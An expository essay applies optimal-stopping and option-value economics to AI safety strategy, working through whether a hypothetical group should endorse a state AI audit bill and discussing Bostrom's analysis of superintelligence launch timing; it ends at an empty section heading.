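# When to stop deliberating and commit in AI safety strategy under short timelines

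## What stopping and committing mean in AI safety strategy

AI safety strategy is the work of deciding which actions would make advanced AI less dangerous, and when to take them. At any moment, the people who do this work in think tanks, grant-making foundations, government offices and AI companies can keep studying their options, or pick one and put money and staff behind it. Many suspect they have little time for either, because they think *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may be only a few years away. If so, each month of study risks missing the chance to act, while a hasty decision risks backing something useless or harmful. Statisticians have studied this kind of choice since the 1940s under the name *optimal stopping*, and some of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

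### Whether to back an audit law

Suppose a six-person group with two years of funding follows AI legislation in one American state. A legislator there has a bill that would require the developers of the largest AI models to hire outside auditors to check whether the developers follow their own safety rules. She wants the group's public endorsement, its testimony and one of its staff for the whole session, and she wants an answer soon.

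The group is invented, but Illinois has already passed a similar bill. The audit requirement separates the Illinois bill from the AI safety laws of California and New York, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The case for saying yes is that the bill would require an outside auditor to check whether an AI company does what its own policy promises. Brundage complained in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that nobody outside the company has to check this.

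One argument against such a law is that it may end up helping the companies it covers, because large companies can afford audits more easily than their challengers can. In *AI Regulation*, researchers at Stanford describe auditing as effective but expensive, and ask whether licensing, another regulatory tool, strengthens the dominant companies. Drafters can ease this concern by exempting small companies. According to the law firm Akerman, the Illinois law covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

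Who picks the auditor may matter more than what the audit costs. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that several leading proposals would let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* warns that several labs publish safety frameworks too vague for any auditor to check. Lenient audits of such frameworks would give the largest companies official certification without making anyone else safer.

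So the group does not know whether its support would help or harm on balance. This is *sign uncertainty*, and it differs from not knowing how *much* good an action does. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks it is the normal condition of the field. In a remark that opens *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, he puts the odds of doing good at worse than 51 to 49, though he still thinks the work is worth doing. If the odds are 51 to 49 and the good and bad outcomes are equally large, acting without knowing the sign yields, on average, 2 per cent of the effect the group hopes for (0.51 minus 0.49). If the group could learn the sign first and act only when it is positive, it would get 51 per cent, some 25 times as much. The LessWrong user who compiled the list tentatively puts the chance that the field has done net good so far at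 about 60 per cent. At 60 to 40, the same calculation gives 20 per cent without knowing the sign and 60 per cent with it, so learning the sign first only triples the result. Both multiples are upper limits, because no real investigation settles the sign completely.

### Deliberation, commitment and the window

*Deliberation* here means work whose only product is a better choice of action. For the group, that would be reading the bill, talking to antitrust lawyers, arguing among themselves, or forecasting what the big companies will do. Building a better tool for monitoring AI systems is not deliberation in this sense, because the tool is useful whatever anyone decides. *Commitment* means putting money, people or reputation into one action in a way that can't be undone without significant loss. A friendly phone call to the legislator commits the group to very little. Testifying for the bill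 is a commitment, because fewer people will listen to the group if it later denounces the bill.

People often underrate how hard a step is to undo. One argument for continuing AI safety research of doubtful value is that it is easier to stop a programme than to start one. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* replied that the opposite is often true, because it can be very hard to stop something once people draw salaries for doing it. An audit law would create a profession of people paid to do audits. The harder a step is to take back, the more the group gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. This gain is called the *option value of waiting*.

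The *window of influence* is the period in which a given action can still change the outcome. The group's testimony can change the bill while the committee is amending it, and can influence votes until the last one. After that it has no effect, though other actions, such as commenting on auditing standards, have longer windows. The group can't know exactly when its window will close, since the sponsor may lose interest or the leadership may pull the bill. It is therefore useful to consider the *closing rate*, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that an open window closes. At a hypothetical λ of 5 per cent a month, the window has about a 74 per cent chance of still being open after six months.

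*Lead time* is the time between committing to an action and the action taking effect. Legislation has a long lead time because the bill has to pass and come into force, and then somebody has to write auditing standards and train auditors before the first audit can produce any useful information. The group has to commit at least that long before the date by which it needs results.

That date depends on AI progress as well as on the legislature. A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, and they are *short* when much of that distribution falls within the next few years. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that for many purposes plans should produce results before transformative AI arrives, because its arrival is likely to disrupt plans that would produce them later. An endorsement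 could therefore come in time for the vote but still be too late, if the first serious audit happens after the systems it was meant for have changed the world.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave a stronger warning about waiting, which it said could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly.

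For the audit group, stopping too early means endorsing the bill before finding out, for example, that one clause lets developers choose their own auditors. In the mildest case, a staff member spends a year on a law that does nothing instead of working on a better project. If the law does harm, the group has also used its reputation to make things worse, and repeal would need a new majority and a fight with the people who now earn a living from audits. The possibility of harm makes stopping too early a more serious error than the two international reports suggest, since they discuss only measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary.

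In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave a general reason to expect errors of this kind. He wrote that people are "nearsighted" about time: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see which part matters or what would help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at once was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he was writing when most of the risk seemed decades away, and this reason for delay weakens as the threat gets closer. He also made an exception for "course setting", meaning work to find out whether an effort is headed in the right direction, which is worth more the earlier it happens. Deliberation is a form of course setting, so his argument for delaying direct work does not apply to it.

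Stopping too late means that the group is still reading when the chance to influence the bill passes. It may have an excellent answer by then, but too late to use it on this bill. How much of the work is still useful depends on the *horizon*, the number of decisions, or the time, left in which the group can still use a lesson. If legislators in ten other states will bring similar bills over the next decade, the group can use what it learns from missing one vote on the others. It might even treat the first bill as *exploration*, trying an option mainly to learn about it, and save *exploitation*, using the option that looks best now, for later ones. It can't do this if there is only one bill and one session.

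Lateness also comes in degrees. An endorsement in the last week may still win a vote, but it comes too late to change the text and fix a badly drafted audit clause.

### What a stopping problem is

A *stopping problem* has a payoff that improves with information, a penalty for delay, and a rule that compares them. The textbook case in Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* is the sale of a house. One offer arrives each day, and each day costs the seller a fixed amount c. If she accepts an offer of x on day n, she ends up with x − nc. A better offer will come eventually, but she has to judge whether it will be better by more than the cost of waiting for it. She should sell when the current offer is at least as much as she can expect to get by waiting, minus the cost of the extra days. Much depends on whether she can still accept earlier offers. Some opportunities in AI safety strategy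 expire, such as a legislator's request for an answer this session.

Ferguson also describes a problem from statistics that is closer to the audit group's situation. A statistician has to choose an action without knowing some fact that its result depends on. Before she chooses, she can buy observations one at a time, at a fixed price each. She needs a rule for when to stop buying and a rule for what to do once she has stopped. It helps to keep the two rules separate, because the group can be quite sure that more reading is pointless and still have to decide whether the answer is yes or no.

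A *stopping rule* in AI safety strategy is a rule that a group sets in advance for when to end deliberation and act. It can depend only on what the group has already seen. For example, the group might agree to decide on 1 March, or sooner if its lawyers reach the same view of the auditor clause. It can also name a *trigger* in advance, which is an observable event that starts an action or reopens a decision, such as an amendment that weakens the auditors' independence. How fast deliberation improves the payoff matters too. If eight weeks of work would deliver half of the total improvement that deliberation could bring to the group's choice, the *learning half-life* is eight weeks.

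Real strategy differs from the textbook problems in two ways. First, Ferguson's decision-maker knows the probabilities behind what she observes, whereas the group has to guess how likely a lawyer's memo is to change its mind. Second, the seller's costs grow steadily, whereas the group loses everything at once if its window closes. One of Ferguson's exercises is closer to the group's situation. A burglar adds to his fortune with each job, runs the same risk of arrest every time, and loses everything if he is caught. His risk per job corresponds to λ. Whether the group should wait another month depends on λ and on what it would learn in that time. The next section sets out this calculation.

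### Why doing nothing has a value

Ferguson's definition includes a payoff for never taking an observation and another for never stopping. In the house sale, the first is zero, and the second is minus infinity because the costs continue forever while the house stays unsold. Strategists tend to leave out both payoffs and weigh backing the bill as if nothing would change while they abstained.

If the group stays out, the bill may pass anyway, perhaps with a worse auditor clause than the group would have asked for. It may also fail, in which case the companies will keep checking themselves. Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, argues that this default already favors early release, because executives who release a model early get a larger share of the gains than of the losses. Ord, writing for Forethought, similarly argues that uncertainty about AI's arrival will probably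 last until it arrives, so people who wait for clarity are in effect choosing one of the bluntest responses available.

Abstaining can still be the right choice. If the law would mostly entrench the largest developers, staying out is better than supporting it, and the six people can put two years of work into something else. But a group that is still deliberating when the session ends has the same effect on the bill as one that decided in February to stay out, and it has used up months that the other group could spend on other work.

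### Commit, investigate or hedge

Some people would commit sooner because they think time to act is running out. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no first step will be perfect and that the greater risk now is "waiting too long to take one".

Others would keep investigating, because if they are wrong about whether an action helps or harms, their effort is wasted or makes things worse. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes bad regulation and greater centralisation of power, and suggests that overconfidence may bias the field towards action.

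A third answer is to hedge across possible arrival dates for advanced AI, because nobody knows which is right. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would suggest, while some people continue projects that need many years.

Hedging depends on *leverage*, which is how much a given effort changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives outreach to high-school students as an example of work that is most useful if there is plenty of time. Six people can hardly cover every possible arrival date, and Ord thinks his argument matters more for the field's whole portfolio than for any one contributor.

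The disagreement between committing and investigating is less about time than it seems. Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, thinks time is desperately short, but he doesn't ask anyone to act without knowing whether a policy would help. He says we already know it would help to make a chief executive check with an auditor, insurer, regulator or other outsider before releasing a billion-dollar model, and that anyone who doubts this should name a specific drawback. The paid-referee problem is a specific drawback, but it applies to only one way of choosing auditors, and the group can check whether its own bill uses that method by reading a few pages.

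The head of the French think tank CeSIA also wants action now. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, he calls further study of well-understood risks "a form of avoidance". He concedes that he may be wrong about whether some AI regulation does more good than harm, and would like to fund research that could prove him wrong. He tells people who fear locking in a bad law that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, the risk of inaction is far greater than the risk of lock-in. This argument assumes that the law lowers the chance of a takeover. If it does not, a high risk of catastrophe is no reason to back it, and makes it worse to waste political effort on it.

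The advocates' positions may also reflect their interests. Two of them have run organisations that depend on advocacy, and Lehane works for one of the companies that a badly drafted audit law might entrench, a danger he himself mentions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) seeks a middle course between the camps, in which the government avoids overregulating in the short term while building up its capacity to act. Following that advice, the group would reread the audit bill to see whether it gives the state knowledge it can use later or mainly locks in today's arrangements.

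## Testing whether a decision can wait

The audit group needs to know whether an endorsement today is worth more than the chance to decide later with better knowledge. It can answer that without settling whether committing is better than investigating in general. Economists developed a method for making this comparison in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about forests, and it applies to an audit bill with few changes.

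### The option value of waiting

Economists used to judge irreversible projects like any other, recommending them if the average of their possible benefits exceeded their costs. Two papers from 1974 explained why this goes wrong when better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to sacrifice public forests for a ring road around Paris. He concluded that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

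The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later restatement by one of these three economists, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone for a year, after which she will know what the land is worth in either condition. If she develops it now, she can't go back, and all she can expect is the average benefit of developed land. If she waits, she can pick whichever use turns out better. Write D for next year's benefit from developed land, P for next year's benefit from preserved land, and E for the average over everything that might happen. The option value of waiting is then:

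E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The left-hand term is what she gets on average if she learns before choosing, and the right-hand term is what she gets if she has to choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learned and choose as she would have without it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the averages anyway.

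OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a forest that its owner could convert to farmland. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Converting it one period late yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out can preserve the forest if the information is there and otherwise convert it for 140 instead of being left with 60.

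Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment. In their model, a firm can build a factory now, knowing it can't undo the spending, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Building now gives up the chance to see the price first, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the factory's cost. Fisher proved that in the simplest two-period case their option value has the same formula as the environmental one, although the OECD cites later work that separates the two concepts.

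The group should therefore compare an endorsement with the value of deciding later. Showing that it is better than nothing isn't enough.

### The audit bill in numbers

Suppose the group scores staying out as 0. It thinks its endorsement has a 60 per cent chance of doing good, scored as +100, and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm, scored as −80. Endorsing now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average, which would be enough to go ahead under the old rule.

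Suppose a year of study would show for certain whether the endorsement helps or harms. The group would then endorse only if it helps. That gives a 60 per cent chance of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of 0, or 60 on average. The option value is 60 − 28 = 32, which is the expected harm the group avoids by learning first.

But the group gets the 60 only if the window is still open when the study ends. If the window has a chance p of closing during the year, waiting is worth 60 × (1 − p), which is more than the 28 from acting now as long as p is below 53 per cent. At the illustrative closing rate of 5 per cent a month used earlier, the window has about a 46 per cent chance of closing within a year. Waiting is then worth about 32, so the group should wait, but the margin is small.

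No real study gives certainty. Suppose this one gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time, whether the endorsement would help or harm. The group will then see a favourable result in two situations:

- The endorsement helps and the study is right, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 per cent and contributes +45.
- The endorsement harms and the study is wrong, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 per cent and contributes −8.

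If the group endorses only after a favourable result, it gets 45 − 8 = 37 on average. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the window closes in the meantime is below 24 per cent. If the window has a 5 per cent chance of closing each month, the group should endorse at once, even though waiting would be right if the study were perfect.

In the third version, the group can get a harmful law repealed quickly, so an endorsement that turns out badly loses 10 points instead of 80. Acting now is then worth 60 − 4 = 56 points. Even a perfect study raises this only to 60, so the group should wait for it only if the window has less than a 7 per cent chance of closing.

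| Harm if the endorsement is a mistake | Accuracy of the study | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Wait only if the chance of closing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −80, permanent | 100% | 28 | 60 | 53% |
| −80, permanent | 75% | 28 | 37 | 24% |
| −10, after repeal | 100% | 56 | 60 | 7% |
| −10, after repeal | 75% | 56 | 56 | never |

Whether the decision can wait depends on how reversible the step is, how good the study is, and how likely the window is to close. Reversibility has the largest effect in this example, and the group has some control over it because it can ask the legislator for a clause that ends the law after three years unless the legislature renews it. Amazon also sorts its decisions by whether it can reverse them.

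The chance of reversal is easy to overestimate, however, because the new auditors would fight repeal. If repeal succeeds only half the time, a mistake loses 45 points on average, acting now is worth 42 points, and the limit for a perfect study rises from 7 to 30 per cent. The group also has to notice the harm before it can ask for repeal.

The result also depends heavily on the two scores. If the harm is −140 instead of −80, acting now is worth only 4 points, and the group should wait for a certain answer unless the window has more than a 93 per cent chance of closing. According to the OECD, researchers who estimated option values for tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered much less than valuing the forest properly to begin with, including its benefits to the rest of the world. The group may likewise learn more from spending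 an hour estimating how much harm a bad audit law would do than from refining its estimate of p.

### Studies that cannot change the choice

In the last row of the table, where the group can get a bad law repealed for 10 points, a study that is right three times in four is worth nothing because the group would endorse whatever the study found. There is a 15 per cent chance that the study gives a false alarm about a good endorsement, which adds 15 points to the expected value of endorsing anyway, and a 30 per cent chance that it correctly warns about a bad one, which subtracts 3. Endorsing despite an unfavourable result is therefore worth 12 points more than staying out. Waiting for the study would take a year and risk missing the vote, without changing the decision.

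Even when the harm is permanent, an unreliable study can be worthless. With the original scores, an unfavourable result changes the group's choice only if the study is right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Below this level, the group would endorse even after an unfavourable result, so the value of waiting falls to 28 points, the same as acting now, before any deduction for the closing window. If repeal were easy, the study would have to be right about 94 per cent of the time to change the choice.

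Before it begins a study, the group should write down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing in every case, the study has no value for this decision. A forecast of how many auditors the state will need probably wouldn't change what the group does. But the group might well withdraw its support over whether developers may choose their own auditors, so studying that question could affect the decision. How long to continue a useful inquiry depends on how quickly it improves the decision.

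The knowledge also has to arrive while the group waits because, as Fisher points out, the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's original result assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The Illinois audit law gives the group some independent learning, since once auditors there begin work, the group can see how strict they are without having endorsed anything.

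Other facts can be learned only after a commitment. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines the extreme case, in which a decision-maker gets new information only by committing irreversibly. The usual reason for delay then disappears, because she would learn nothing by waiting. The group may be in this position if its concern is how companies in its state would respond to the wording of its bill. A pilot audit with a willing company might give it part of the answer with a smaller commitment.

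### When doing nothing is irreversible too

In the forest example, the owner who waits still has her forest, but greenhouse gases accumulate while people wait for better climate science. The OECD describes irreversible losses from both acting and waiting. A government can't recover the money it spends on early emissions cuts if warming turns out to be mild, but if it delays and warming turns out to be severe, it can't reverse the warming it allowed.

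Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a case in which doing nothing is the irreversible mistake, which they call a "sin of omission". A town discharges nutrients into a lake, and beyond some unknown point another species will permanently replace the trout, even if the town later treats its discharge. If the town controls its pollution and later learns that the lake was safe, it can start polluting again. In this case, the prospect of learning more is a reason to act early, since the town can use the new knowledge only if the trout are still there.

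Fisher and Hanemann handle both kinds of case by comparing the value of later information if one acts now with its value if one waits. The prospect of learning favours whichever choice leaves the information more useful. This comparison is a better guide than the advice to keep one's options open, because in many decisions each choice closes some options.

Economists who applied the idea to global warming found that it gives no general answer. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed emitting less today, which avoids irreversible damage, against investing less in pollution control, which avoids equipment that turns out to be wasted. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, tested the common claim that the prospect of better information calls for larger cuts today. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming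 doesn't meet the conditions Larry Epstein published in 1980 under which such claims hold. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, also found no simple rule when uncertainty is small.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what determines whether a decision should wait. They compare two societies that face the same risk from a pollutant, but only one expects its scientists to learn more. That society has a reason to cut pollution less today, because it can adjust its later cuts to what the scientists find. It also has a reason to cut more, because its future now depends on those findings, and people who face a more variable future tend to save for it. Gollier and colleagues call the first strategy "learn then act" and the second "act then learn".

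Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. Economists measure risk aversion by how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer, and *prudence* by how much more people save when their future becomes less certain. Leaving aside the irreversibility of the pollution, the prospect of learning favours early cuts only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. In the most common economic model, this requires relative risk aversion to be below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so in practice the condition is little help in deciding whether to cut early.

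Their numerical example shows how large the effect can be when the condition holds. With relative risk aversion at 0.5, they let science improve until a report could move the odds of severe damage from even to 70–30. The best level of consumption today fell from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if society could not remove the pollutant later. With relative risk aversion at 2, better science raised the best level of consumption today if the pollution was removable, and had no consistent effect if it wasn't.

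Against these critics, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than most economists recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later. This still doesn't justify a general presumption in favour of waiting. The +100/−80 example shows only part of the difficulty, because it compares average outcomes and ignores any extra aversion to the worst ones.

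The example can also include the harm done by waiting. Suppose the window is sure to stay open, but a year without outside audits permanently loses part of the good the law could do. For instance, a developer might release the weights of a dangerous model, which no later law can recall. If the year loses 20 of the 100 points, waiting for a perfect study is worth 48 instead of 60. If the window might also close, the limit on the chance of closing falls from 53 to 42 per cent. If the year loses more than 53 points, the group shouldn't wait, even if the study would be perfect and the window would never close. This matches the original limit of 53 per cent because losing half the benefit for certain is as bad, on average, as a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it.

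### If nobody can put a number on the sign

All these calculations assume a 60 per cent chance that the endorsement helps. A sceptic may say that nobody knows this number or could know it. An audit law might make one company more careful, push another to move its work abroad and persuade a third that it has done enough for safety. These effects lead to further ones, and a small change in how they combine would make the overall effect bad instead of good. On this view, the 60 per cent only expresses a feeling, and the 53 per cent limit derived from it is also arbitrary.

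The objection is serious, but it isn't an argument for waiting. Ignorance justifies delay only if delay will reduce it. The OECD makes the same point about climate catastrophes, whose probabilities are largely unknown. Waiting can still help if it reveals something about those probabilities, but not if they will stay unknown. If the group believes that no feasible study would reveal anything about the sign, it should stop studying and use what it already knows to choose between endorsing and staying out.

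One way to make that choice is to ignore probabilities and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is called the *max-min* rule. Bouglet and Vergnaud, in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*, applied the rule to irreversible choices under total uncertainty and got results similar to those of the standard theory, with important differences in size. The rule is too strict for the audit group. Endorsing could lose 80 points and staying out scores zero by definition, so the group would stay out. It would still stay out after a favourable study, because in practice any study might be wrong. A field that followed the rule would never back anything that might do more harm than good.

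Dislike of unknown odds can also favour action. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list it among three effects that may justify preventive measures before the science is complete. They also warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence. A company that wants lenient audits or none has a reason to call for further study.

A more useful reply is to replace the single number with a range and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the six members can agree only that the chance of doing good is between 50 and 70 per cent. If harm is permanent and the study is perfect, waiting is better as long as the window's chance of closing is below 80 per cent for a member who puts the chance of doing good at 50 per cent, or below 34 per cent for one who puts it at 70 per cent. All six should therefore want to wait if the window has a 20 per cent chance of closing, and to act if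 it has a 90 per cent chance. Anyone who puts the chance of doing good below 44 per cent should not endorse now, however fast the window is closing, because acting would be worse than staying out.

If the chance of the window closing is between 34 and 80 per cent, the answer depends on a number the group doesn't have and may not find by arguing longer. Changing the action can help more. If the group can get the bill written so that a mistake really does lose only 10 points, the same range of opinions gives limits between 4 and 10 per cent. Members who disagree about whether the law is a good idea could then still agree to endorse it now, unless the window is almost certain to stay open.

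## Working out how long to keep investigating

In the last section, the audit group could either endorse the bill now or decide after a year of study. In practice, it can stop studying on any day. Another week of study would improve its decision a little, but the window might close during that week. The group should stop when the expected loss from that risk exceeds the expected gain from a better decision. Under two simplifying assumptions, a short formula gives the stopping date.

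### The stopping date, step by step

Let a be the value of the best choice the group can make today, and b the value of the choice it would make if it had learned everything deliberation could teach. In the earlier example with permanent harm, a was 28 points and b was 60. Assume first that learning is smooth and slows down, so that in each learning half-life the group closes half of the remaining gap between a and b. After a time t, its choice is worth

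V(t) = b − (b − a)e^(−kt)

where k, the learning rate, is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the half-life.

If the closing rate λ is also constant, the window is still open at time t with probability e^(−λt), so a plan to decide at time t is worth V(t)e^(−λt) on average. A later section covers how to estimate λ.

Now suppose the group has worked until time t and is considering one more day. The day improves its choice at the rate V′(t). It also carries a risk, at the rate λ, of losing the whole of V(t). Going on is worthwhile as long as V′(t) is larger than λV(t), so the group should stop when

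V′(t) / V(t) = λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth of V. If the window has a 5 per cent chance of closing each month, the group should continue while a month of work improves its choice by more than about 5 per cent of what the choice is already worth. That percentage falls as the group learns, while λ stays the same, so the two can be equal only once. Inserting the formula for V(t) gives

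k(b − a)e^(−kt) = λ[b − (b − a)e^(−kt)]

and solving for t gives the stopping date:

t* = (1/k) ln[(b − a)(k + λ) / (λb)]

If the result is negative, the group should decide at once.

The formula is easier to use with H for the half-life and M for the *median window*, the time by which the window has an even chance of having closed. It then becomes

t* = H × log₂[(1 − a/b)(1 + M/H)]

The group should stop investigating once its choice is worth M/(M + H) of what it would be worth with full knowledge, where M is the median window and H is the half-life. With a median window of two years and a half-life of one year, that fraction is two-thirds. A group that starts out better informed reaches it sooner.

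The audit group's window has a 5 per cent chance of closing each month, so its median length is about 13 and a half months. With the half-life of eight weeks used earlier, the group should investigate for about four months. That plan is worth 43 points on average, compared with 28 for endorsing today. If the half-life is a year, the formula still gives about two months of study, but this adds less than half a point, so the group might as well endorse now.

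### How the window and the starting point change the answer

The next table keeps the half-life at one year and sets b at 1. In one column, a is 0.4, the value of the choice the group can already make. In the other, a is zero because the group thinks the action is as likely to help as to do equal harm.

| Median window | Investigate for, if a = 0.4 | Investigate for, if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22 months | 31 months |
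| 2 years | 10 months | 19 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0 months | 7 months |

A shorter window shortens the investigation in both columns, but it rules out investigating altogether only when acting today is worth something. If a is 0.4, investigation is worth starting only when the median window is longer than two-thirds of the half-life, which here is eight months. With a pure toss-up, acting today is worth nothing, so some investigation is always worthwhile because any learning is an improvement. In the last row, the group studies for seven months with a median window of six months, so it will probably miss its chance. It loses nothing by trying, since the chance was worthless to it without the knowledge.

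People who disagree about how long to deliberate may therefore disagree about a. Karnofsky put the odds of doing good in this field at 51 to 49. At those odds, a is about 4 per cent of b, and a group with a two-year window should study for 18 months. At 60 to 40, it should study for exactly a year. With a six-month window, the group should study for six months at 51 to 49 and act immediately at 60 to 40.

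These dates only need to be approximate. With a one-year half-life, a two-year median window and a = 0.4, the best plan is to stop after 10 months, which is worth 0.497. Stopping after 6 or 15 months instead lowers that value by less than 3 per cent. But waiting three years to decide is worth only 0.33, less than acting on the first day.

### Fast and slow learners both stop early

The speed of learning affects the date in a less obvious way. In the following figures, the median window stays at two years and *a* stays at 0.4.

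| Learning half-life | Investigate for |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 1 year | 10 months |
| 2 years | 6 months |
| 3 years | 0 months |

A group that learns very fast has soon learned most of what it can, while one that learns very slowly gains too little each month to justify the risk of waiting. Investigations are therefore longest, at a little over ten months, for groups with half-lives of about ten months.

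"We still know very little" is therefore a poor argument for further study when people have already studied the question for years. Their ignorance may mean that a is low, which is a reason to continue, but it also suggests that their half-life is long, which favours stopping.

### Why the size of the stake cancels out

If somebody persuades the audit group that its bill matters a thousand times more than it thought, a and b both grow a thousandfold, and t* does not change because the formula contains only their ratio. Higher stakes make another month of study more valuable and a missed window worse, in the same proportion. "Too important to rush" and "too important to delay" are therefore equally weak arguments when they rest only on the size of the stakes.

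An online essay on how long to think before a decision that could determine humanity's future reaches the same result with three models. In all three, the thinker starts with a 50 per cent chance of being right, can never exceed 95 per cent, and has a learning half-life of ten years, which the essay calls very optimistic for the AI safety movement.

In the first model, the thinker wins or loses $1 million on a bet and gives up a salary of $50,000 a year while thinking. The best thinking time is 3.3 years. In this model the size of the bet does affect the best thinking time, because the salary stays the same however large the bet is. The audit group is in a similar position to the extent that its payroll limits its deliberation.

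In the second model the winnings can be invested, so each year of thinking loses a year of growth. The stake now cancels out, so the answer depends only on how quickly the thinker learns and how quickly the investment grows. The thinker should take 3 years if the investment grows 30 per cent a year, and 1 year if it grows 100 per cent. The formula for t* gives the same answers when a = 0 and the growth rate replaces λ.

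In the third model, growth accelerates from an initial 8 per cent a year to an economic singularity in 2047, when it becomes infinite. The best length of time to spend thinking is 6.77 years. The essay treats this as its most striking result and infers that people facing an explosion should spend nearly all of the calm period before it thinking.

The essay's equation doesn't support that. The singularity is 22 years away, so 6.77 years is less than a third of the time available. If growth stayed at 8 per cent forever, the same equation would give 9 years, so the approaching explosion shortens deliberation by more than two years. The third answer is longer than the 3 years and the 1 year in the second model only because growth starts out much slower.

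Anyone whose closing rate λ is rising should still stop when the proportional growth of V equals λ, but they need to use the value of λ at that moment. An audit group that expects legislators to lose interest faster next year should stop earlier than one that expects this year's rate to continue. If the danger is instead concentrated in a single known date, such as a committee vote, λ is close to zero until shortly before the vote, and the group can keep working until it has just enough time left to prepare its testimony.

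### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same mathematics to the much larger decision of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Launching it might kill everyone, and safety work lowers that risk over time. But while the world waits, people die who could have lived much longer with its help. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if the launch goes well.

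His best launch date is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is 1 in 40 before the launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 afterwards (m₁). Apart from m₁, this is the audit group's formula, with r as the learning rate and m₀ as the closing rate. We subtract m₁ because people get some value from the years they live while waiting, whereas the audit group gets nothing from its bill until it acts. Safety research is not pure deliberation, because it improves the AI system as well as the choice, but the calculation is the same.

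Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, his formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The delays depend heavily on what Bostrom counts as a loss. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the launch would take place with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and it faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year from other causes, ordinary deaths no longer limit the delay. The same formula for t* then gives a delay of about 38 years and a risk at launch below 1 per cent. His result about fast and slow progress still holds under this aim, although the delays are no longer short. Bostrom leaves that perspective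 for later work and says that his analysis alone supports no particular policy.

Bostrom also drops the assumption that learning slows down steadily. Safety researchers now have to work on weaker systems than the one they will eventually need to make safe. Once that system exists, they can study it directly, and he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and in some it is to reach that stage sooner. The audit group can expect a smaller burst of progress when auditors in Illinois publish their first findings. If it looks only at how much it learned last month, it may stop investigating just before its best source of evidence arrives.

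### When nobody knows the rate of learning

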